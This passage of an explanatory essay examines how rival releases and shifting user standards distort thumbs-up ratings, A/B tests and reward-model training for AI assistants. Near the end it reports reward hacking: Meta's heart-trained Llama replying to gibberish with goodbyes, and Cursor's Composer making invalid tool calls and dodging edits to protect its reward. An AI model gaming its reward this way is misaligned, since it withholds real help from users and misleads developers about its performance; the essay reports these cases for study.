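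After an upgrade, some of this evidence is harder to use, because a drop in thumbs-up ratings is sudden and affects one product whether the new model is worse or users simply miss the old one. The provider can still compare the two models on fixed prompts, but someone has to decide how much warmth should count, and users disagree about that.

### Products with a model menu

Some products let users pick a model from a menu, so they can switch with one click, often at no extra cost, and without moving their work to another company. When someone rejects one model's answer and asks another model the same question, the choice is close to a direct comparison of the two.

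Companies use these choices as feedback. GPT-5 came with a router that decides which model handles each request, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists "when users switch models" among the signals that continuously train the router. When Altman brought GPT-4o back, he said OpenAI would watch its usage in deciding how long to keep older models. OpenAI later justified retiring GPT-4o partly by citing the 0.1% figure.

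The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only paying users could choose it, and they had to choose it over the default. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Claude Code shows how strong a default can be. After Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort, users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new setting even after being notified that they could change it. Switching models doesn't always signal dissatisfaction, though, since a person may use a fast model for simple questions and a slower one for difficult work.

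The model that answers may not be the one the user selected. In September 2025, Wu notes, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could override that choice in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics. A user who thought GPT-4o had turned cold might have been rating a different model. To interpret the thumbs-down, OpenAI would need to know both which model the user had selected and which one wrote the answer.

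A menu with both models also sorts users by taste. In the earlier example, the new model has a thumbs-up share of 77% just after launch. If the provider restores the old model and all the warmth-focused users return to it, the new model keeps only the task-focused users and its share rises to 82%. When the provider later retires the old model, the warmth-focused users come back and the share falls to 77% again, even if nobody's standard has changed.

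Notice periods can spread that fall over weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* gave users 30 days' notice that GPT-4.5 would be retired from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3. Some people will switch as soon as they hear and others on the last day, so a change in who uses the new model can look like a gradual rise in users' standards.

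## What A/B tests remove and what they leave

A provider can avoid much of this confusion by running an A/B test, as Meta and OpenAI do, because the test assigns users to the old or new model at random. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, has chapters on the method's well-known weaknesses, including uneven groups, leakage between versions and long-term effects. Random assignment deals well with users' alternatives on the first day of a test, but less well after that.

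### Random assignment and users' alternatives

Each user in an A/B test normally stays with one version. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) advise companies to run the versions at the same time and keep each version's share of users fixed.

Suppose 20,000 users take part and 4,000 of them also use a rival. Random assignment puts about 2,000 of the 4,000 in each group, and 95% of the time the number in a group will fall between about 1,945 and 2,055. The company doesn't need to know who these people are. Random assignment also roughly balances anything else that affects a user's standard, including habits and past experience that nobody recorded.

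If a rival releases a stronger model during the test, users' standards should rise by about the same amount in both groups. The thumbs-up share falls in both, but the release doesn't by itself create a difference between them. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper, lists "competitor moves" among the outside events that random assignment spreads across both groups. Subtracting one group's log-odds from the other's removes r, much as having one person compare two answers side by side does.

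A company that replaces the old model for everyone on the same day has no simultaneous control group, so it has to compare different periods, and users' alternatives may have changed between them. Kohavi and Longbotham describe this kind of launch as an inefficient experiment, in which the company watches its metrics over time and withdraws the change if they look bad.

Random assignment works only if one group's version doesn't affect the other group. Kohavi and Longbotham note that this assumption can fail in communication tools and shared documents. It could also fail for AI assistants if someone in the old model's group watches a colleague use the new one. The test itself would then have given that person an outside option, which would lower their ratings of the old model.

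One person can also end up in both groups. In an experiment for Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), users kept the same assignment for up to 78 days, but anyone who logged in, logged out or reset a browser cookie then counted as a different user. Someone with separate work and home accounts for the same assistant could likewise get the new model at work and the old one at home.

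### The same improvement in two different months

Suppose a new model improves q by 0.3 for every user. The provider could test it before a rival's release, or after that release has raised every user's standard by 0.8.

| | Old model | New model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before the rival's release | 80.0% | 84.4% | 4.4 points |
| Test after standards rise by 0.8 | 64.2% | 70.8% | 6.6 points |

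Both tests are fair and the improvement is the same in both, but the gain in points differs because a given change in log-odds moves the thumbs-up share most when the share is near 50%. When 80% of ratings are already thumbs-up, fewer users are close enough to the borderline for a small improvement to change their rating. A provider that launched only models with a gain of at least five points would reject this one in the first month and accept it in the second.

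Comparing log-odds instead of percentages largely solves this problem, since the gain is 0.3 in both tests. The solution isn't exact if users differ. If half of each group has tried the rival, the two models' overall shares differ by 0.29 in log-odds, slightly less than the true improvement.

A rival's release may also change how much users value the improvement, and no change of scale corrects for that. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that a new feature may interact with later changes in competing products. For example, a new model may be better than the old one at finding errors in spreadsheets. Once a rival does this well too, users may start to notice when the old model misses an error, which would widen the new model's lead, or they may stop being impressed when the new model finds one, which would narrow it. An A/B test's result therefore applies to the period in which the test ran, and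 a company that relies on an old result may need to repeat the test after a major release.

### Pooling ratings over a changing rollout

Companies often start a test with a small share of users on the new version, in case it has a serious fault, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Changing the share during the test can reverse the result if the company then combines the ratings from before and after the change. In the next example, a rival releases a model between the first and second weeks, just as the provider expands its test.

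| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the release | 80% of 100 ratings | 78% of 900 ratings |
| Week after the release | 70% of 500 ratings | 68% of 500 ratings |
| Both weeks pooled | 71.7% of 600 ratings | 74.4% of 1,400 ratings |

The new model scored two points higher than the old model in each week but almost three points lower overall, because five-sixths of its ratings came from the week when users were harder to please, compared with just over a third of the old model's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. With so few ratings, the new model's two-point lead could be due to chance, but the same proportions would produce the same reversal with a million ratings.

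A before-and-after comparison would have been even more misleading. If the provider had switched everyone to the new model between the weeks, it would have compared the old model's 78% with the new model's 70%, and a two-point improvement would have looked like an eight-point drop.

Microsoft (2009) used a similar example in a talk on its experiments. A website has a million visitors a day, and 1% of them see a new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The new version converts a higher share of its visitors than the old one on both days, 2.30% against 2.02% on Friday and 1.20% against 1.00% on Saturday. Over the two days together, it converts a lower share, 1.22% against 1.68%, because most of its visitors come on Saturday, when people are less likely to convert.

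The remedy is to compare the versions within each period, then average the results across periods, using the same weights for both versions. In the AI example, each week produced half of all ratings, so the weeks get equal weight. The new model then scores 75% and the old one 73%, which restores the two-point lead.

*Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, shows that changing the share of visitors who see each version during a test can mislead even if nothing happens outside the product. In its simulation of two million visitors to a fantasy football site, frequent visitors tend to arrive earlier in the week than infrequent ones, and the two groups respond differently to a new page. When 10% of visitors saw the new page all week, 3.90% of those on the current page signed up for a premium account, compared with 3.71%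 on the new one. When the new page's share rose from 10% to 50% halfway through, the pooled figures were 3.62% for the current page and 3.95% for the new one, so the company would have launched the worse page. Weighting the two halves of the week equally gave 3.89% and 3.73%, close to the original result.

The post also warns about multi-armed bandits, algorithms that send more users to whichever version is ahead. Because a bandit keeps changing the split, the two versions' users come from different mixes of days. In the football example, a common bandit algorithm usually chose the wrong page, and in 267 of 300 simulations it produced fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test. A provider that used a bandit to choose between models during a rival's launch could likewise choose the worse model.

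### When the groups lose different people

Even with a fixed split, the groups may not stay comparable. A better model may keep users who would otherwise have left for a rival, and these may be the hardest users to please.

Suppose each group starts with 700 easy-to-please users and 300 demanding ones. A rival releases a strong model, and in the following week each user who stays rates one answer. The old model's figures come from the earlier example, in which demanding users leave.

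| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among easy users | 88% | 90% |
| Approval among demanding users | 40% | 50% |
| Demanding users who leave | 200 | 50 |
| Thumbs-up out of all ratings | 656 of 800 | 755 of 950 |
| Thumbs-up share | 82.0% | 79.5% |

The new model pleases both kinds of user more often and retains 150 more users, but its thumbs-up share is lower. A provider that looked only at that share would keep the old model and continue to lose its demanding users.

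A check on group sizes would catch this. Experimenters call it a sample ratio mismatch when group sizes differ from the planned ratio by more than chance would explain. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) treats a mismatch as a practical sign of selection bias, which invalidates conclusions from the test. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend that a company's software hide the results if chance would produce so large an imbalance less than once in a thousand tests. With 950 users left in one group and 800 in the other, the probability is about three in ten thousand, so software following this rule would hide the results.

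But the company also needs to count the users who are still active and those who rate, because a check on everyone assigned would show 1,000 users in each group and no problem. Sadeghi and colleagues note that metrics that leave out some users are more prone to a mismatch, and that a mismatch can appear partway through a test if one version makes people more likely to return.

*The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper on running experiments over the internet, points out that different kinds of people may drop out of two groups even when the same number leave each. If the old model lost 200 demanding users and the new model lost 200 easy ones, a check on group sizes would miss the difference. The company could look for it by comparing the remaining users in each group on data from before the test, such as how often they gave a thumbs-down or asked coding questions.

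Uneven losses have occurred in recent experiments. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on whether positive feedback encourages people to contribute online, lost 32.8% of its control group and 28.5% of one treated group, mainly because people deleted their questions. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear, so 20.7% of the surviving control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in that treated group. Losses can also be uneven when few people drop out. In one of the two studies in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, only 2.8% dropped out overall, but the rate was significantly higher in one condition than in the other two. Some of those who dropped out had never received an AI message because of a technical failure.

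When users leave the groups unevenly, the usual protection is to analyse everyone assigned to each group, including those who left. This preserves the balance that random assignment created, but it requires an outcome for every user. Sadeghi and colleagues explain that a missing value can count as zero for measures such as clicks or time spent, since someone who never came back made no clicks. A missing thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't be treated as zero in the same way, because the user gave no verdict.

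Dividing by everyone assigned doesn't show which model is better either. In the example, the new model received more thumbs-up per assigned user than the old one (0.76 compared with 0.66), but also more thumbs-down (0.20 compared with 0.14), because more of its users were still there to complain. It is better to measure an outcome that every user has, such as whether they are still active or how often they come back. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend sessions per user for search engines, partly because a worse search engine can increase the number of searches in the short term while driving people to alternatives later.

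If the company wants to compare thumbs, it can calculate a range of possible results. *Good Question!* used a method that Lee proposed in 2009, which removes the surplus from the group that kept more people. The new model's group has 150 more raters than the old model's. Removing 150 raters leaves a thumbs-up share of 75.6% if they all gave a thumbs-up, or 94.4% if they all gave a thumbs-down. Among the people who would have stayed with either model, the new one could therefore be anywhere from 6 points worse to 12 points better. In this example, it is actually 3 points better, but the company couldn't tell that from the ratings. The method also assumes that the new model didn't drive away anyone the old one would have kept.

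### Novelty, attachment and earlier tests

In most tests of a new model, both groups have used the old one, so only the group given the new model has to get used to a change. Experimenters distinguish between a novelty effect, in which interest in a change starts high and then fades, and a primacy effect, in which people need time to adjust before they benefit from the change.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people expected Outlook.com, clicked again when the Mail app opened, and tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users further. A new AI model might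 likewise attract a burst of ratings just because it behaves differently.

Attachment to the old model has the opposite effect. Suppose the new model raises q by 0.5, but in the first week users miss the old model's manner enough to lower q by 0.6. Approval falls from 73% to 71%, and a one-week test would favour the old model. If users then stop missing it and their standard stays the same, approval rises to 82%. Given the protests over GPT-4o, a provider can't assume that the feeling fades within a week or for everyone.

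Experimenters also tend to see novelty and primacy effects where none exist. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a Microsoft test in which both groups received the same version, yet a supposed new feature seemed to start badly and improve steadily over four days, as if users were learning to like it. Early results vary so much that, when there is no real difference, the first day's figure has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected after three weeks. The researchers found no experiment in which novelty or primacy caused a significant result in one direction to later become significant in the other. Their evidence comes from websites, though, where people had less reason to become attached to the old version than GPT-4o's users did.

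One way to avoid both effects is to compare only new users, who have no earlier version to miss. But some of them may have come from a rival, and new users may want different things than long-time users do.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose another method that keeps everyone in the analysis. They subtract the change in the old version's metric since the first period from the change in the new version's. If a rival's release lowers both metrics by the same number of points, its effect cancels out, and the remaining difference should reflect how users adapt to the new version.

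This method can give wrong results for thumbs ratings. In the two-month example, a rival's release widened the new model's lead from 4.4 to 6.6 points although nobody had adapted. If the release had come in the middle of one long test, the method would have counted the 2.2-point increase as learning. In log-odds, it would correctly have shown no learning. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate learning from outside events that change the size of the effect, though they consider large distortions from seasonal changes rare.

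Earlier tests can also make groups differ before a new test begins, because some companies reuse the same groups of users in one test after another. Kohavi et al. followed two groups at Bing after a 47-day experiment, when both were back on the same version. The groups still differed in how often people visited, and the difference took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, a bug had given one group a very bad experience, and that group's behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

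If a company gives one group a strong candidate model in May, withdraws it, and reuses the same groups in June, the people who had the better model may judge the June models by a higher standard. Kohavi et al. recommend randomly reassigning users for every test, which spreads the people affected by the last test across both groups. They also suggest comparing the new groups on data from the days before the test and reassigning users again if the groups already differ. This makes the comparison fair again, but the May users keep their higher standard, so thumbs-up shares in June may be lower in both groups.

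### Google's study of how users learn

A long test can also mislead because users' standards can rise as they get used to a better model. Suppose the old model has q = 2, the new one has q = 2.5, and both groups start with a standard of r = 1. Approval is 73% for the old model and 82% for the new one. After two months, the new model's users have a standard of 1.5, and approval is 73% in both groups. The company might conclude that the new model's early lead came only from novelty.

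Engineers at Google faced a similar problem when they studied whether people who see many poor adverts gradually stop looking at adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that such changes in behaviour are often much smaller than a new version's immediate effect. Seasons and other updates also change that immediate effect during a long test, and the researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models.

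They solved the problem by changing the experiment. Both groups first receive the same version, to confirm that they are alike. One group then gets the new version, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups receive the same version again, in what the researchers call the post-period. Any remaining difference must therefore come from what the groups saw before.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, so the researchers added a second experiment. Each day, it gave the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one. Comparing this sample with the long-term group on the same day shows how much the longer exposure has changed people's behaviour so far.

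Across ten changes to Google's advertising system, people became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on the quality of the adverts they had already seen. Their willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and a single learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. Google used the findings to give users' satisfaction more weight when ranking adverts, and over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. A short test might have supported showing more adverts, because the loss in future clicks would not yet have appeared.

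The design suits thumbs ratings because a company can't randomly assign people to use a rival, but can randomly give some users a better model of its own. In the two-month example, suppose both groups get the old model in the post-period. If the new model's users have raised their standard to 1.5, they will approve 62% of the old model's answers, while the other group still approves 73%. If the new model was only a novelty, both groups should approve 73%.

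This test would probably be harder to interpret with AI users than it was with Google's searchers. People who have just lost a model they liked may give thumbs-down in protest, which would look like a higher standard. Giving both groups the new model instead would avoid the protest, but one group would then be seeing it for the first time. Hohnhold and colleagues measured clicks on adverts, so the speed of learning they found may not apply to people's standards for AI answers. A standard raised by the provider's own model may also behave differently from one raised by a rival that people chose to try.

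### Why ratings have to be grouped by user

Each person rates responses by their own standard, so several ratings from the same person aren't independent. Someone who has just discovered a better rival model may give ten thumbs-down in a week, all because their standard rose. A company that counts these as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident in its result.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which every user provides the same number of ratings, m. Applied to a thumbs-up share p based on n ratings, it is

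variance = p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same user. If ρ is 0, the ratings are independent and the term in square brackets is 1. If ρ is 1, each user always gives the same verdict, so their ratings after the first add no information.

Suppose each group has 1,000 users who give ten ratings each, with a thumbs-up share near 75% and ρ = 0.3. The term in brackets is 3.7, so each group's 10,000 ratings carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is 2.3 points, but a company that treated all the ratings as independent would calculate 1.2. It would take a two-point lead as a real improvement, though the lead could be due to chance.

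Deng and colleagues consider the simple formula unrealistic because real users give very different numbers of ratings. They prefer the delta method, which uses each user's total thumbs-up and total ratings, and works out the uncertainty of the overall thumbs-up share from how those totals vary between users. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) shows that economists' usual correction for grouped data gives the same answer.

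The company also has to decide how much weight to give each user. The ordinary thumbs-up share gives more weight to people who rate often. Averaging each user's share instead gives everyone the same weight. According to *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019), the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If each group has ten heavy raters who give 50 ratings each and 500 people who give one, the heavy raters have half the weight in the ordinary share but only about 2% in the per-user average.

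| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among heavy raters | 60% | 70% |
| Approval among people who rate once | 80% | 76% |
| Share of all ratings | 70% | 73% |
| Average of users' shares | 79.6% | 75.9% |

The new model scores higher than the old one when every rating counts equally, but lower when every user counts equally. To estimate how many people a launch would please, the provider should average each user's share of thumbs-up ratings, although this leaves out people who never rate. But if it trains on every rating with equal weight, ten people will supply half of the training data. A rival's release that changes those ten people's standards will then affect the next model far out of proportion to their number.

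## What shifted feedback does to a model trained on it

An A/B test compares ratings from the same days, but a training set may combine ratings from many months and several versions of a model. Suppose 80% of version A's ratings in July were thumbs-up. Version B then replaced it, and in October, just after a rival's release, 70% of B's ratings were thumbs-up. B is as good as A, so the whole drop comes from users' higher standards. The company then trains a reward model on ratings from both months.

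### A reward model trained on single ratings

The usual training loss for a reward model fitted to thumbs, binary cross-entropy, is smallest when the predicted chance of a thumbs-up equals the observed share for every kind of answer the model can tell apart. In log-odds, the best-fitting scores are

version A, July: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

version B, October: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

The reward model's inputs don't include the date or the rival's release, so training can only link the 0.54 gap to something in the text. If B opens every answer with a short summary and A never does, answers with a summary will score 0.54 lower.

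The error is smaller when the two models' styles overlap. Suppose 80% of A's answers and 20% of B's end with a question, and the question doesn't affect anyone's rating. With equal numbers of ratings from each month, the answers that end with a question come mostly from July and have a thumbs-up share of 78%. The others come mostly from October and have a share of 72%. The reward model will add 0.32 in log-odds to the score of an answer that ends with a question.

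These errors matter because reinforcement learning magnifies small differences in score. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances the score against this penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose two equally good answers, one in each style, start out equally likely. With β = 0.5, the answer in A's style becomes 2.9 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1 it becomes about 220 times as likely. The effect would be smaller in practice, because developers stop before reaching this optimum and combine several rewards. Even so, a ten-point fall in approval could remove a harmless habit, or a useful one. If B's summaries had raised quality by 0.3, B would still have scored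 0.24 below A, and the company would have trained the model to drop summaries that made its answers better.

### Choices by one user at one time

Paired choices avoid this error because r cancels when one user compares two answers. A and B are equally good, so users are equally likely to choose either one in both July and October, and a reward model trained on both months' choices learns no difference between the styles. If B's summaries really were worth 0.3 in log-odds, users would choose B 57% of the time in both months.

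The cancellation requires the same user to judge both answers at the same time. A company that has only thumbs ratings might try to build preference pairs by matching a liked answer with a disliked one. Suppose it draws one July rating of A and one October rating of B at random. A gets a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of draws, and the reverse happens in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. If the company keeps only these two kinds of draw, A wins 63% of the pairs, which is a gap of 0.54 again, so the rival's effect is still in the data.

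Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model could be trained without pairs. They took a public set of paired choices, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for companies that have only thumbs ratings, but every label came from a choice between two answers, so the test didn't include changes in raters' standards that could have misled the model.

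### What reinforcement learning cancels

Suppose a rival's release lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. This shift cancels out if the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt with each other. The loss in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) does this by subtracting the average score of a prompt's answers from each answer's score. If four answers score 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the differences are +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. If all four scores fall by 0.54, the average also falls by 0.54 and the differences stay the same.

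The formula for the best model gives the same result. Adding a term h to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(h / β), and this common factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. So the October fall would do little harm if the reward model linked it to the prompts, for example because many of them mentioned that month's news, but it does harm when the reward model links it to the style of the answers. In a group of four equally good answers, two in A's style and two in B's, those in A's style would score 0.27 above the average and those in B's 0.27 below it.

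If a company uses thumbs directly as rewards, counting 1 for up and 0 for down, each prompt normally has only one rated answer, so there is no group to compare it with. The company then has to subtract a baseline from elsewhere, such as the average approval in earlier data. The formulas in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) show what happens if it still uses July's baseline in October.

| October ratings, 70% thumbs-up | Current baseline, 0.70 | July's baseline, 0.80 |
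|---|---|---|
| Weight on each approved answer | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Weight on each rejected answer | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| Average weight | 0 | −0.10 |

With the old baseline, training discourages the average answer. This does no lasting harm if the current version of the model wrote the answers, which researchers call on-policy training. Making one answer more likely makes others less likely, so if training pushes every answer by the same amount, and each answer appears as often as the model would write it, the pushes cancel on average. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), an on-policy baseline reduces random variation in the updates without changing their expected value.

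The pushes don't cancel if an earlier version of the model wrote the answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that negative rewards on such data drive the model as far as possible from the rejected answers and, without safeguards, eventually make it produce degenerate output. Researchers at Meta set the baseline below the average when they train on old data, so that the model learns more from successes. A baseline left over from before a rival's release is too high, so it has the opposite effect.

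Some algorithms include a fixed minimum standard. One method described in *Don't Let Gains FADE* uses as its baseline either the group's average reward or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 0.75, July's 80% approval would leave the weights balanced between successes and failures. October's 70% would put more weight on failures, although the answers were just as good.

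### Fixed thresholds and approved answers

A fixed acceptance threshold can teach a model to do less. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

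0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, for an average reward of +0.05. If a rival's release raises their standard by 0.54, acceptance falls to 20% and the reward to −0.05. The model then learns to stop making these suggestions, although the code is as correct as before. Users who no longer want the suggestions may prefer this, but Tab gives less help because a competitor improved.

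Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on possible edits elsewhere in the code. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones. The account gives no evidence that a rival's release caused the reduction.

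Training only on approved answers also fails to cancel a general rise in users' standards, because the rise removes a larger share of some kinds of answers than of others. Suppose a company has 1,000 rated coding answers and 1,000 rated writing answers, and users approve 50% of the coding answers and 95% of the writing answers. If the standard rises by 0.54, approval falls to 37% for coding and 92% for writing. The training set loses about a quarter of its coding examples but only 3% of its writing examples, so coding, where users are hardest to please, falls from 34% of the set to 29%.

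A rival can also change which features of an answer people value. Suppose that in July, users chose a spreadsheet answer that included a check of its formula over a shorter answer 55% of the time. By October, after seeing a rival check formulas well, they choose it 70% of the time. Comparing answers in pairs or groups doesn't cancel this change, because it raises the value of one answer and not the other. A company would often want its model to learn such a change, since it reflects what users now want. But if users had only come to associate the rival's headings and bullet points with good work, training would teach the model the formatting without the quality.

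### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and its reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model directly on answers labelled good or bad, without paired answers or a separate reward model. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO also has a reference point, which is easy to mistake for the user's standard.

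For each answer, KTO computes an implied reward, which is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point, z₀, is the average of this quantity over the answers that the model in training would write. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. KTO then gives each answer a value:

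good answer: λ_D × σ( β × (implied reward − z₀) )

bad answer: λ_U × σ( β × (z₀ − implied reward) )

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count, and β again controls how far the model moves. Training raises the values, but a good answer's value rises only if its implied reward grows more than z₀ does, so the model has to learn what makes the answer good instead of just moving away from its starting point.

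Generating fresh answers to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. The calculation doesn't use the users' ratings. At the start of training the two models are identical, so z₀ is zero no matter how demanding the users are.

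A rival's release enters KTO through the labels. Suppose July and October each supply 1,000 ratings, so the data contain 1,500 good labels and 500 bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the good labels count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones in total, and λ_D = 1 with λ_U = 3 meets this condition. At the start of training, the average push on each version's answers is proportional to

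version A: 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.2

version B: 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.2

KTO would therefore make A's answers more likely and B's less likely, although the answers are equally good. Adjusting the weights to the overall mix of labels doesn't help, because the same weights apply to both months.

KTO gives some protection against mistaken feedback later in training. An answer has less influence the further its implied reward moves from the reference point in either direction, so a mistaken thumbs-down has little effect if the model has already made the answer much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps with noisy feedback, but it could also keep the model from learning from difficult examples it needs. At the start of training, though, a thumbs-down caused by a rival counts as much as any other.

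In their experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that needs pairs of answers. They made most of the labels by splitting existing pairs into a good answer and a bad one. Both these experiments and Han and colleagues' test show that unpaired labels can work well, but neither shows what happens when the people giving the labels become stricter.

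### Meta's training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues built a reward model from the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant gave to about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week, and this link was stronger than for thumbs-up. Of the million training examples, 10% had a heart. The other 90% counted as negative, although most had received no reaction.

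The developers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts.

| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions in an A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
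| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users often give hearts as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and at the strongest setting the model sometimes replied to gibberish with a goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

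The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The reported 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from less than 1% to about 19%. That interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger if some users supplied many prompts.

Meta's reward model is more exposed to a rival's release than an ordinary thumbs model in one respect. It counts a missing heart as negative, so its score depends on how often pleased users react as well as on how many are pleased. If a rival's release cut hearts from 0.10% to 0.08% of messages, any style the assistant adopted at that time could lose 0.22 in log-odds, even if users liked the answers as much as before and only reacted less often.

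The A/B test was well protected from changing standards because all three versions ran at the same time. A check on ten earlier versions was also well protected. In that check, the reward model's average scores closely tracked the changes A/B tests had measured in how often users gave hearts (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues also tested the reward model on conversations from after the training period, but their measure doesn't depend on the overall share of positive labels, which they note often changes with user feedback, so it couldn't reveal a general fall in hearts. They don't mention rivals' releases or describe any correction for changing standards.

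The goodbyes can be explained without a rival, because people would give hearts at the end of conversations even if Meta's assistant were the only one available.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training loop that releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' work with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model on them and tests the result before release. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also had 10.3% less delay, which may account for some of the improvement.

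Both measures depend on the alternatives users have. A programmer who knows a better tool may delete an edit they would once have repaired, or complain about one they would once have tolerated. But a short cycle leaves little time for standards to change. At the rate of drift on Chatbot Arena, rejections would rise by about 0.01 percentage points in five hours. The data also come entirely or almost entirely from the version in training, so a shift that affects all answers equally should cancel on average.

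The cycle gives less protection against a rival that changes what users value. Cursor could train thirty or more updates in the week after the rival's release, each on the new reactions. It is less likely than a company that pools months of ratings to penalize a harmless style because a competitor improved, but its model will follow a change in taste sooner. Jackson and colleagues describe no correction for the alternatives available to users. They keep the data fresh because old data would make training harder and raise the risk of overshooting.

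Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. A rival's release didn't cause either problem, but stricter users would reward risky edits less, which would give Composer more incentive to avoid them.

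Other developers learn from what users do next instead of from their ratings. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that users finally left in a file, and acceptance of its suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The finished code depends less on how strict a user feels that day, because the model learns from the corrected code both when the user rejects a suggestion angrily and when they fix it without complaint. But users may write the final code with other AI tools, so Tencent's model could learn to imitate some text that a rival's model wrote.

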